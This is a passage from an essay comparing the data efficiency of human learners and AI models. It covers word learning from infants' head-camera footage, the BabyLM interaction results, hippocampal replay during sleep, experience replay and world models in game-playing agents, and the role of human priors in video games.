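The order of early visual experience may also help learning. Saber Sheybani and colleagues trained several kinds of network on head-camera footage from infants of different ages. Networks that began with footage from the youngest infants did best, apparently because very young infants see slow, simple scenes. This is the clearest evidence that infants' experience forms a natural curriculum, although it concerns vision in the first year and not language.

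Researchers have found it hard to determine how much a machine can learn from such footage. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on SAYCam without labels and tested them on various visual tasks. On average, these networks performed 65 to 70% as well as one trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million web photographs, compared with 19% for an untrained network. Training on footage from a single child was about as useful as training on a tenth of ImageNet.

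In 2021, Emin Orhan estimated that such methods would need between a million and a billion years of natural video, depending on the algorithm, to recognise objects as well as a person. In 2023 he estimated that a network with 2.5 billion adjustable numbers could do it with 20,000 hours, or about five years of a child's waking life. The earlier estimate had increased only the amount of video, while the later one also used a more suitable algorithm, a larger network and sharper images. Changing the learner therefore reduced the estimate by a factor of more than 100,000, while the kind of data stayed the same. Both figures are extrapolations, and the 2023 experiments used at most 5,000 hours of video.

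### Matching words to pictures

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on about 61 hours of one child's SAYCam recordings, roughly 1% of the child's waking time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network received video frames paired with what people were saying at the time. Training moved its internal representations of a frame and an utterance closer together if the two had occurred together, and further apart if they had not. If people often say "ball" when a round object is in view, the representations of the word and the object end up close together.

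In the test, the network saw a word and four pictures from the same child's footage and had to choose the picture that matched. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On photographs of objects against plain backgrounds, it scored about 35%. So a general method with no built-in knowledge of words or objects can learn some of a toddler's first nouns from a small fraction of the child's experience, but much of what it learned did not transfer beyond the child's own surroundings.

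*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the study with all three children and seven times as much transcribed speech. The method worked for each child, though its accuracy varied. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger dataset, with 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. In a test covering 60 common objects, the best model picked the right photograph out of four 81.6% of the time.

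That model's visual system had already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. When Frank and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on the children's footage, accuracy was far lower at every amount of data, though above chance. The gap remained when they tested the models on frames from children's cameras, so the switch from home video to tidy photographs doesn't explain it. Using footage from more children didn't improve accuracy when the researchers held the hours of video constant. The standard method lacked a good way to learn to see from this kind of video.

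Most of what people say to children does not refer to anything in view. Frank and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models to judge whether each utterance referred to something visible, and it selected 10% of them. Human checks suggested that the true figure was nearer 16%. Training on the selected utterances alone raised accuracy to 88.8%, and removing them from the full set cut accuracy sharply.

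*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) measured how well words match pictures in different sources, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1. A set of captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and children's footage 0.01. Two standard kinds of model trained on 863 hours of the children's footage scored near chance on a test of nouns, adjectives and grammar. The same designs did nearly as well as a widely used commercial-scale model when trained on a similar number of captions, so for these algorithms a child's data are worse than data from the web.

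### Another way to watch the same video

A different algorithm learns much more from the footage. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network to predict what a scene will look like a fraction of a second later. The network receives one full frame and a random tenth of the next, and fills in the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, and the few visible patches of the second are enough to show how they are moving. To do well, the network has to learn which parts of a scene move together.

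The researchers can then get information about a scene from the trained network by altering its input. To find the edges of a cup, they shift one small patch of it and see what else the network predicts will move. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the cup. Similar methods give the motion of each point and, with two views of the scene, its distance.

After training on 868 hours of children's footage, roughly three months of waking life, this network tracked motion and picked out objects about as well as systems trained on human labels. It judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy. It performed similarly when trained on 132 hours from a single child, about 13 waking days.

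The same study directly compares the new network with V-JEPA 2, a leading video model, on predicting simple physical events, such as a hand pushing one object into another. V-JEPA 2 was nearly perfect after training on its usual large collection of video but did much worse after training on the children's footage. The new network was nearly perfect after training on either. The test is lenient, since a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was, but both algorithms took the same test.

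Aw and colleagues also trained a network on one child's video in a single pass, in the order the child lived it, shuffling clips only within spans of five minutes to a day. It did about as well as with ordinary training, so the natural order brought no clear benefit. The child's recordings began at nine months, too late to include the slow, simple scenes that helped Sheybani's networks.

The network has no words, and it can't keep track of an object that disappears from view. The researchers also wrote its procedures for finding objects and distances by hand. They suggest that evolution may have supplied the brain with similar procedures, which would count as a prior. Within those limits, the experiment shows that a machine can learn a good deal about the physical world from a few months of a child's visual experience, without choosing where to look.

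### The reply that recordings are passive

Defenders of active learning can argue that all these machines missed the active part of the child's experience. The child turned her head, picked up the cup and babbled at her father, but the machine received only a recording of the result, like the yoked learners who saw examples that somebody else had chosen. Bambach's result suggests that part of the benefit survives, because a toddler's choices make the pictures better for any viewer. But the recording can't adapt to what the machine has and hasn't learned.

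Caroline Rowland and colleagues (2025) made this point the basis of a general account of language learning that they call constructivist. They argue that children learn language by taking part in it, with all their senses and with other people who respond to them. Children's attention, memory, movement and understanding of others also grow as they learn, so an hour of talk offers more to a two-year-old than to a baby. On this account, what learners get from a recording depends on their skills, and no transcript could capture what makes a child's experience valuable.

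Two results from Frank and colleagues fit this account. Their models began matching words to pictures after fairly little data and then improved slowly. By their first birthday, children have had more hours of experience than the models got but know few of the test words, and they then improve quickly during their second year. Better memory, attention and social understanding could all produce that acceleration.

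The other result is that the model learned more from the useful tenth of utterances than from all of them. A toddler who follows her mother's gaze can often tell that "what a big dog" is about the thing by the gate, while "we're late" is not about anything she can see. A learner who could find the useful tenth unaided would need at most a tenth as many words, which matches the central guess for what active learning saves. But the result applies only to common nouns, and Gemini sorted the utterances after training on far more language than any child hears.

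The framework is hard to test with recordings because, when a machine fails on a child's data, Rowland can blame the missing interaction and Feng the inferior algorithm, and the failure fits both explanations. The broadest version is hard to reconcile with Aw's network, which learned about motion, depth and objects from passive video. The severely paralysed children who understood grammar at a normal level show that a learner doesn't need much physical activity. The version that remains plausible is that learning language depends on other people's responses, which those children did receive.

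The 2025 BabyLM Challenge tried a simple form of this by letting a small model, the student, learn from the responses of a larger one, the teacher. In the winning entry, the student wrote an ending to a story and the teacher rated it for coherence, readability and creativity. Training then made the highly rated endings more likely. Charpentier and colleagues report these scores, which average results on the language tasks and on the measures of resemblance to people.

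| Model | How it learned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Text only | 36.2 |
| GPT-2, organisers' interactive baseline | Text, with a teacher correcting its writing | 37.3 |
| BLM, winner of the interaction track | Text, with a teacher marking its stories | 37.6 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | Text only | 43.5 |

Giving GPT-2 a teacher added about one point to its score, while replacing GPT-2 with a better learner added seven. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry in the interaction track outperformed the text-only models. The track also received too few entries to justify keeping it separate, so the organisers folded it into the main competition in 2026. The result is evidence against the idea that any kind of feedback will close the gap. It is only weak evidence about conversation, because the track had just ten models from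 four teams, and getting marks for a story is very different from hearing a parent's reply to "what's that?"

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would let the learner's actions affect what it experiences next. It might point at or ask about something in a simulated kitchen, and a caregiver would then name it. The learner would encounter most words while the things they referred to were in view, without a commercial model sorting the words beforehand.

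The caregiver would almost have to be a program, because even the smaller BabyLM budget amounts to 5,000 hours of talk at 2,000 words an hour. But a program trained on trillions of words may pass on knowledge that no parent's remarks would contain, such as well-chosen examples of every rule of grammar. To control for this, the researchers could give a second, identical learner a recording of everything the first one saw and heard. A third could get the same number of words from the same caregiver, produced with no learner to respond to. If the first learner beat the second, the advantage would come from controlling its own lessons. If the second beat the third, the advantage would come from lessons that were better for any learner, as with Bambach's toddlers.

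The researchers would have to run the test with more than one learning algorithm, because RoBERTa learned a great deal from the same conversations that gave GPT-2 no particular advantage. They would also have to count how often each learner rereads the data, or limit every learner to the same number of passes. Sight could be tested in the same way. Aw and colleagues suggest that their network could learn to choose its own actions, and that researchers could compare its choices with the children's head and hand movements in the videos.

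BabyLM entrants already save copies of their models every million words up to 10 million and every 10 million up to 100 million, so we could easily compare how many words each learner needed to reach a given score. Suppose a passive GPT-2 needs 100 million words to score 75% on BLiMP. If an interactive GPT-2 needed only 10 million, interaction would have cut the words required by a factor of ten. If it needed 90 million, the reduction would be too small to explain much about children, at least for grammar. Children would have to take comparable tests at known ages, and the tests would have to be ones they can pass, since we can't measure how efficiently two-year-olds learn with a test they fail.

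## What does replay during sleep and rest add to learning?

A child hears most remarks once, but her brain may go over some of them again while she rests or sleeps. This replay would give her more practice than she gets from hearing the words alone, so it could help explain why people need so little data. Neuroscientists have recorded replay in rats and, less directly, in people. Computer scientists have built versions of replay into programs, and some programs now learn from a small fraction of the experience earlier ones needed.

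### Place cells in sleep

Rats and people need the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to form new memories of places and events. Many of its cells, called place cells, fire only when a rat is in one particular spot. Wilson and McNaughton (1994), in *Reactivation of Hippocampal Ensemble Memories During Sleep*, recorded large groups of these cells in three rats during a spatial task and during deep sleep before and after it. Cells that had fired together during the task, because their spots overlapped, were more likely to fire together in the sleep afterward than in the sleep before, which served as a control for pairs that had always fired together. Cells that had been silent, or whose spots lay apart, showed no such change. The effect faded during each sleep.

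Later recordings showed that the cells also fire in the order the rat visited their spots, but faster. *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay* puts the speed at about 20 times that of the original experience in the hippocampus and 5 to 10 times in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. At 20 times the original speed, a two-second run takes a tenth of a second to replay. Much of this fast replay happens during sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of rapid activity in the hippocampus during deep sleep and quiet rest.

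The speed of replay may itself help the brain learn. Many connections between neurons strengthen only if one cell fires within a few hundredths of a second before the other. When a rat takes a second to get from one spot to another, the cells for those two spots fire too far apart to meet this condition, but replay at 20 times the speed shortens the gap to five hundredths of a second.

Some replay runs at about waking speed or slower. Louie and Wilson (2001), in *Temporally structured replay of awake hippocampal ensemble activity*, found that during REM sleep, the stage when most vivid dreams occur, cells in rats' hippocampus repeated sequences of activity lasting tens of seconds to minutes at about their original speed. *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* reports that replay in the striatum, a region involved in practised movements, ranges from less than a fifth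 of waking speed to 20 times faster.

### A fast store that teaches a slow one

The theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995, gives a reason why the brain would store an event in one area and then replay it to another. They proposed that the hippocampus records events quickly, while the cortex learns slowly by making small adjustments to connections that many memories share. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex, which mixes them with older knowledge. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* notes that two-stage theories of this kind also explain why people with hippocampal damage can't form new memories and lose recent ones more than old ones.

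A tiny network shows why the mixing matters. Suppose it predicts whether an animal flies (1) or doesn't (0) by adding one number if the animal is a bird and a second if it is a penguin. After training on robins, the first number is 1 and the second is 0, so the network predicts 1 for a robin. It also predicts 1 for a penguin, which is wrong. When it is then trained on a penguin, a standard learning rule splits the correction evenly, changing the numbers to 0.5 and −0.5. The prediction for penguins is now right, but the prediction for robins has fallen to 0.5.

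If the network has stored both examples, it can repair the damage by training on the robin and the penguin in turn. Each round halves the remaining error, so the prediction for robins after each pass over the penguin goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and so on. After seven passes the error is below 1%, and the two numbers are close to 1 and −1, which fit both birds. Without stored examples, the network would need to encounter seven penguins, with robins in between, instead of one.

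In this example, replay adds no information, but it lets a slow learner manage with less real experience because it can't get everything out of an event in one pass. The theory therefore predicts that replay will help most when new knowledge has to fit in with old knowledge that it partly contradicts.

### Cutting ripples short and making them longer

If replay causes learning, animals deprived of it should learn more slowly. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes an experiment in which researchers trained rats to find food in an eight-arm maze, then detected each ripple while the rats slept and cut it short with an electric pulse. These rats learned the maze more slowly than rats that received pulses between ripples, and their performance stayed worse. *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010) reports a similar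 result from a tighter comparison, in which each rat learned two tasks a day and the researchers disrupted ripples only in the rest period after one of them. The rats learned that task more slowly.

Researchers have also lengthened ripples by making cells in rats' hippocampuses respond to light, then shining light for a tenth of a second whenever a ripple began. This roughly doubled the ripples' length. The rats had to visit the two side arms of an M-shaped maze in turn, remembering during a 20-second wait which one they had visited last. With longer ripples they chose correctly more often, and they reached 80% correct in fewer sessions than rats that got no light or got it at random moments. Longer ripples therefore made the rats more sample-efficient, at least on this task. They didn't help with the easier half of the task, which was returning to the central arm. The longer ripples included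 additional cells, many of them representing the side arms, instead of making the same cells fire again.

Other experiments found little or no effect. Kovács, O'Neill and colleagues (2016) blocked ripples in the sleep after rats first explored a new place, and the rats' place cells still formed a stable map of it (*Optogenetically Blocking Sharp Wave Ripple Events in Sleep Does Not Interfere*). Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) found that disrupting ripples during waking did not affect memory for locations (*Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*). *Recognition of post-learning alteration of hippocampal ripples by convolutional neural network differs* describes mice bred as a model of Alzheimer's disease that had half the normal rate of ripples but could still consolidate memories of a maze. In *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive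 map for learning*, disrupting ripples made rats' routes less stable after they had found the best one, but did not reliably change how many trials they took to learn.

Replay's contribution to learning seems to depend on the task. *The 9th annual computational and systems neuroscience (cosyne) meeting*, a conference report, describes Shantanu Jadhav's finding that suppressing waking ripples hurt rats' memory for what they had just done but not for places that stayed the same. The electric pulse used to suppress a ripple also stops whatever else the hippocampus was doing at the time, so these experiments can't show that the loss of replay alone caused the impairment. Even the rats that did worst without ripples still learned the maze.

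### Replay in people

Direct recordings from inside the human brain are rare, as *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* notes, and most come from patients who have electrodes for medical reasons. In one such case, described in *Learned Motor Patterns Are Replayed in Human Motor Cortex during Sleep*, a participant learned to move a computer cursor through a pattern, controlling it with electrodes in the motor cortex, and the same sequence of brain activity reappeared during sleep.

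Abdellahi, Rakowska and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted memory reactivation elicits temporally compressed reactivation linked to spindles*, used scalp electrodes instead. They taught 48 people two sequences of key presses, with a tone for each key, and played the tones of one sequence while the people slept. A program trained on the sleeping brain activity after each tone could tell, better than chance, which key a person was pressing or imagining in recordings made while awake. The researchers stretched short segments of the sleep recordings to the length of the waking ones and estimated that the memories were replayed 3 to 20 times faster in sleep. Twenty was the fastest speed they tested, so the upper limit could be higher.

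Human replay can also rearrange experiences. *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience* reports that volunteers learned a rule for reordering a series of objects and then saw new objects in a scrambled order. While they rested, their brains replayed the new objects in the order the rule implied, although they had never seen them in that order. This gives the learner something closer to a new example than a repeat of an old one.

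### Naps and new words

Studies of infants provide some evidence that naps help language learning. *Remembering New Words* describes an experiment by Gómez and colleagues in which 15-month-olds listened to strings of syllables where the first always predicted the third, whatever came between them. Half of the infants then napped during a four-hour gap. Afterwards both groups recognised strings they had heard, but only the infants who had napped recognised the pattern in new strings. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers’ Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* reviews a study in which 16-month-olds learned names for two objects. Two hours later, the infants who had napped remembered the names better than they had at first, while those who had stayed awake showed no change.

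Older children benefit too. In *Slow wave sleep in naps supports episodic memories in early childhood* (Lokhandwala and Spencer, 2020), 22 children aged about four remembered a story better after a nap, and still did the next day. The gain was larger in children who spent more of the nap in deep sleep.

But children who nap more don't necessarily learn more. *The Role of Sleep in Retention of New Words* compared children who still napped regularly with children of the same average age who had stopped. Regular nappers who stayed awake after learning new words did no better than chance four hours later, while the other children remembered the words whether or not they napped. In a larger group of children aged 8 to 38 months, *More frequent naps are associated with lower cognitive development* found that frequent nappers had lower cognitive scores. One explanation is that an immature memory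 fills up quickly and needs clearing more often. None of these studies measured how many more times a child who stayed awake would need to hear the words to catch up, so we can't tell from them how much extra data a nap is worth.

### How much a night's sleep matters

The numbers for adults are better. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* (Newbury, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) combined 50 years of experiments in which people missed at least one full night of sleep either before or after learning something. It measured the harm as Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores of the rested and sleepless groups divided by the spread of scores within the groups. The last column, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve, gives the chance that a randomly chosen rested person outscores a randomly chosen sleepless one. That chance would be 50% if sleep loss had no effect.

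| When people lost sleep | Hedges' g | Rested person scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| After learning, all studies | 0.28 | 58% |
| After learning, tested before any recovery sleep | 0.41 | 61% |
| After learning, tested after recovery sleep | 0.18 | 55% |
| After learning, facts and events | 0.22 | 56% |
| After learning, skills | 0.45 | 62% |
| Before learning, all studies | 0.62 | 67% |
| Before learning, adjusted for missing studies | 0.46 | 63% |

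Losing sleep after learning is the better test of replay because it removes the night's sleep in which replay would happen. The effect is small, and it falls by more than half once people have had a chance to catch up on sleep. The true effect is probably smaller still, because studies with unfavourable results seem to be missing from the published literature. The studies that reported their methods most fully showed no clear effect. The average study had only a 14% chance of detecting an effect of this size. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 200 people in each to reach the usual 80%.

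Losing sleep before learning does more harm than losing it afterward. One theory, the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, holds that connections between neurons strengthen all day until the brain has trouble learning more, and that sleep weakens the less useful ones. Tiredness could also explain the difference, because most of these studies taught and tested people without a recovery night. Either way, much of sleep's value may be that it prepares people to learn the next day, which machines don't need.

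Suppose that doubling study time raises scores by half a standard deviation, the unit in which g is measured. The effect of 0.28 that Newbury and colleagues found would then mean that a night's sleep after learning helps as much as studying 2^(0.28/0.5), or about 1.5, times as long. To match studying ten times as long, the effect would have to be about 1.7, six times what they found. Half a standard deviation is only a guess, but no plausible figure would make the effect of sleep equal to that of studying ten times as long.

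### Does sleep improve memories or only protect them?

Sceptics think even the small effect may have little to do with replay. People who stay awake keep encountering new things, which interfere with what they have just learned. Sleep may reduce forgetting simply by preventing this interference.

A well-known 2006 experiment by Jeffrey Ellenbogen and colleagues seemed to show that sleep makes memories more resistant to interference. People learned pairs of words, and the next 12 hours either included a night's sleep or were spent awake. Some then learned a second list that competed with the first. The second list impaired memory of the first much less in people who had slept. Bailes, Caldwell and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure in *Does sleep protect memories against interference?* but couldn't reproduce the result. In *The role of sleep for memory consolidation*, Abel, Nickl and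 colleagues (2023) point out that the original sample was small and that later findings have been mixed.

The strongest evidence that sleep does more than protect memories comes from experiments that play sounds to sleepers. If someone learns two sequences and hears the tones of only one while asleep, sleep protects both equally, but Abdellahi and colleagues cite several studies in which people remembered the cued material better. Protection alone also doesn't easily explain why some infants recognised a pattern in new strings, since both groups remembered the strings they had heard. So sleep probably protects memories and also strengthens or reworks them, which makes the measured effect of sleep an upper limit on what replay contributes overnight to an ordinary memory.

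A trained network doesn't lose what it has learned while it sits idle. If sleep mainly prevents forgetting, it makes up for a weakness that idle networks don't have, so it can't explain why people learn from less data than machines.

### Experience replay in machines

Programs that learn by trial and error have used replay, under the name experience replay, since the early 1990s. DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari video games kept its last million moments of play in memory. After every four moves it drew 32 stored moments at random and learned from them, so it used each moment about eight times on average. Drawing at random also prevented the forgetting of earlier parts of a game that tends to happen when a program learns only from the latest part.

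The order of replay can matter as much as the number of repeats. Suppose a program finds a reward at the end of a corridor ten steps long, and judges each step by the value of the next one. After the first run, only the last step has gained value. Each further run extends that value back by one step, so the program needs ten runs to learn that it should enter the corridor. If it replays the first run backwards, it can learn this from one run and ten quick updates. Brains may do something similar, since both rats and people replay more sequences in reverse after a reward, according to *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*.

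Experience replay can only repeat what has happened, but a program with a world model can also try out actions it hasn't taken and learn from the results the model predicts. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* compares this offline practice with hippocampal replay, which may let an animal picture paths it has never taken.

### Two hours of Atari

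EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) learns a world model of each Atari game from 100,000 moves, about two hours of play. Before each move, it uses the model to look ahead along the most promising lines of play. It also returns to stored moments and uses its current model, which has trained on more play since then, to work out what it should have done.

Researchers score game-playing programs on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 across 26 games, with a median of 1.29. The improved version of Agent57 needed 390 million frames, about a thousand times as many as EfficientZero V2, but it beat the human benchmark on all 57 games.

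EfficientZero V2's average includes some very bad results. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. It scored 112,000 on *Crazy Climber* against the human 36,000, but only 100 on *Private Eye* against about 70,000. The games it wins tend to give points constantly for quick reactions, whereas in *Private Eye* a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. Imagined practice can't solve this problem, because a model built from two hours of exploration that found no reward contains no reward to practise for. Human players already know what a detective game is likely to reward.

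Replay lets a program learn from less data, but it takes more computation. Suppose that for every real move, a program learns from 256 stored moments and simulates 16 moves at each one to decide what it should have done. It would simulate 4,096 moves for each real one. Two hours of real play would then involve more than 8,000 hours of simulated play, so the program is sample-efficient only if we don't count the simulated play.

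### Diamonds without playing

The computer game Minecraft is a harder test, because a player must gather wood, make tools and dig deep before finding a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3, which practises in a world model as well as in the real game, learned to find diamonds from scratch within 100 million steps. At 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of continuous play.

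Its successor, Dreamer 4, never touched the game while learning. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, including their key presses and mouse movements. Training had three stages:

1. The network learned to predict the next frames of video from the previous ones and the player's actions, which made it a simulator of the game.
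2. It learned to imitate what the contractors did in each of 20 tasks, such as mining iron, and to predict when a task would succeed.
3. It played inside its own simulator, starting from recorded moments. Actions that turned out better than it expected became more likely, and those that turned out worse became less likely.

The researchers then tested it in the real game for 1,000 one-hour sessions. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of sessions and an iron one in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. A program built on Google's Gemma 3, which had trained on far more data before it saw the same recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. An earlier OpenAI program, which had learned by imitating 270,000 hours of YouTube video, rarely got past making sticks. The imagined stage of training helped most with the hardest items.

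Dreamer 4 learned mostly from watching. When Hafner and colleagues removed the key presses and mouse movements from all but 100 of its 2,541 hours of gameplay, its predictions of what an action would do kept 85% of the benefit of full labels on one measure of accuracy and all of it on another. This resembles the evidence from children who can barely move, for whom a little control helped a lot. But a person playing two hours a day would need three and a half years to play that many hours, and by then would find diamonds far more reliably than Dreamer 4.

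Imagining a frame takes four passes through the network, and a single high-end chip can produce about 21 frames a second, slightly faster than the game runs. Imagining the contractors' 2,541 hours again would take one chip about 100 days. The researchers trained their models on 256 to 1,024 chips.

Imagined practice doesn't guarantee that a system will need little real-world data either. Waymo and Tesla both train their cars in learned simulators, and Waymo's cars have practised for billions of simulated miles. Yet Waymo's cars have also driven about 200 million real miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles while supervising its software. The cars may need this much real data partly because the network has to fit on a small onboard computer.

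### Rereading and rewriting text

Language models can reuse their data more simply, by training on it again. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. After that, each repeat adds less, until repeats add nothing. Four passes take four times as much computation as one. They reduce the new text needed by about a factor of four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, while the gap in words between people and models is more than five orders of magnitude.

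Rewriting a collection of text lets a model learn more from it. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a method that first finds pairs of related documents in the collection, such as two articles on the same event. A model learns to write one document of each pair from the other, then goes through the whole collection producing new documents. Training on these along with the originals directly teaches a model that two texts can express the same idea, which ordinary training doesn't do because it treats each document separately.

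In tests on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, using up to a trillion tokens, the method beat repeating the same text. On question answering, it gave up to about 60% of the improvement that a model got from 20 times as much real text. The method requires searching the whole collection, training a second model, and writing every new document before the main training can use it. Developers rarely do this while new text costs less than the computation.

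### Does imagined practice count?

Byrnes objects to using replay to explain the gap between people and machines. He imagines a later version of AlphaZero that needs only 100 games on a real board to learn the rules and plays the rest of its 40 million practice games in simulation. He says this would be interesting, but the 40 million would still matter for understanding how the program learns. A person who replays a chess game or an embarrassing memory has usually stopped paying attention to the world, so the replay takes the place of new input and her total hours stay the same. A machine's imagined games, however, add to its real ones. Byrnes also doubts that the brain makes up the difference with large numbers of fast, unconscious simulations.

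His objection works for waking thought but less well for sleep, because a sleeping person couldn't have learned much from the world anyway. The 90,000 hours a 17-year-old has spent awake don't include sleep, so any practice during sleep is extra. How much practice sleep could add depends on how often replay happens, how long it lasts and how compressed it is.

Ngo, Fell and Staresina (2020), in *Sleep spindles mediate hippocampal-neocortical coupling during long-duration ripples*, recorded from the hippocampuses of 14 patients with epilepsy. The patients slept for 428 minutes on average, 356 of them outside REM sleep, and had 1.2 ripples a minute in those stages. At about 50 milliseconds each and a speed of 20 times, the night's replay comes to:

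356 minutes × 1.2 ripples × 0.05 seconds × 20 ≈ 427 seconds

That is about seven minutes of experience. The table repeats the calculation with more generous assumptions. The higher ripple rate, 0.125 a second at 32 milliseconds each, comes from *Physical activity simultaneously improves working memory and ripple-spindle coupling*, which measured ripples in awake people using magnetic sensors outside the head.

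| Assumption | Experience replayed per night | Compared with a 17-hour waking day |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's ripple rate | 7 minutes | 0.7% |
| Higher ripple rate | 28 minutes | 3% |
| Higher ripple rate, plus replay at normal speed throughout REM sleep | 100 minutes | 10% |
| Replay at 20 times normal speed, without a pause, throughout non-REM sleep | 119 hours | 7 times |

The first figure could be too low because an electrode records from only part of the hippocampus, Ngo and colleagues left out ripples that coincided with signs of epilepsy, and small children sleep longer than adults. It could also be too high, because *large sharp wave ripples promote hippocampo cortical memory reactivation and consolidation* reports that in mice only a minority of ripples during sleep reactivate a memory.

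Even the last row, which no recording supports, would multiply a person's experience by eight, less than one order of magnitude. The realistic rows add a tenth or less to that experience. Replay could still matter for the few events the brain selects. Each ripple covers about one second of experience, so 427 ripples could replay a 20-second event 21 times in one night, far more than the penguin example required. If the brain picked events well, replay might save a good deal of real-world repetition, although the small effects of sleep loss suggest that it doesn't for ordinary material.

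If every ripple over 70 years replayed ten-minute chess games, a person would get through about 18,000 games, compared with the 40 million that AlphaZero played. Even unbroken replay every night at 20 times normal speed would reach only 18 million. A computer could run the same kind of replay at any time of day.

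## How much of the gap is left for a better learning algorithm?

Choosing their own examples may reduce the data people need by a factor of ten, while moving about and replaying the day in sleep seem to reduce it much less. That leaves an adult who has learned from roughly 16,000 times fewer words than a frontier model. A better learning algorithm may explain only part of this remainder, because people may also start with better priors, and a brain has many more connections than today's networks have parameters.

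### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues wrote a computer game to measure how much people rely on what they already know (*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, 2018). The player gets no instructions and has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers then redrew the game to hide particular clues without changing the layout or the shortest route. They recruited 120 people for each version.

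| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the enemy | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Same confusing background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
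| Decoy blocks everywhere, hiding which ones are objects | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden together | 20 minutes | 40 |

Hiding all the visual clues made people eleven times slower. They wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. The average may understate the difficulty, because so many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

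To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, the researchers gave several versions of a smaller game to a program that learned by trial and error with a curiosity reward. The program had no prior knowledge of ladders or keys, so disguising them made no difference. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when platforms that worked alike no longer looked alike. Its network did have one prior, which was to treat the same pattern the same way wherever it appeared on the screen, and this redrawing removed the benefit of that prior.

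The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much of the human advantage remains without visual clues. People finished a small, ordinary-looking game in just under a minute, using about 3,000 key inputs, while the program took about 4 million. At the same pace, the 20 minutes people needed for the fully disguised game would be about 60,000 inputs. So even without visual clues, people needed less than a sixtieth as many inputs as the program, and their game was larger and too hard for the programs of the day.

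Even then, people still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. The researchers built one more version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and they found it extremely hard themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Programs have also improved since 2018. EfficientZero V2 beats the human score on most of its Atari games after two hours of play, six times the 20 minutes that people took here. The games are too different for this comparison to measure the gap, but it suggests that people lose much of their lead when they lose their priors.

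Most of these priors can explain only the marginal gap. A player who knows what ladders are for learned it in childhood, so the lifetime count already includes that experience. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. If any of these priors comes from evolution, it is probably the notion of an object, which was also one of the most valuable clues in the game.

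Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it happened to find prizes hidden in empty space.

### Building the concepts in

If priors matter this much, a program that has them should learn quickly. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built one called EMPA and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. EMPA assumes that a game contains kinds of object, that each kind moves in a regular way, that something happens when two objects touch, and that the game ends when the last object of some kind disappears. Within those assumptions, it learns as follows:

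1. It considers many possible rule books for the game, and scores each by how well it explains what has happened so far.
2. It works out which objects it has never seen touch, and plans a route that will bring them together.
3. It uses the best rule book as a world model, and searches through imagined moves for a way to win.

With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible rule books. That is about 2¹²⁵, so 125 yes-or-no answers could pick out the right one if each ruled out half of the remaining rule books. A few hundred well-chosen moves can be enough to find it.

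Tsividis and colleagues scored each player by

efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ moves taken)

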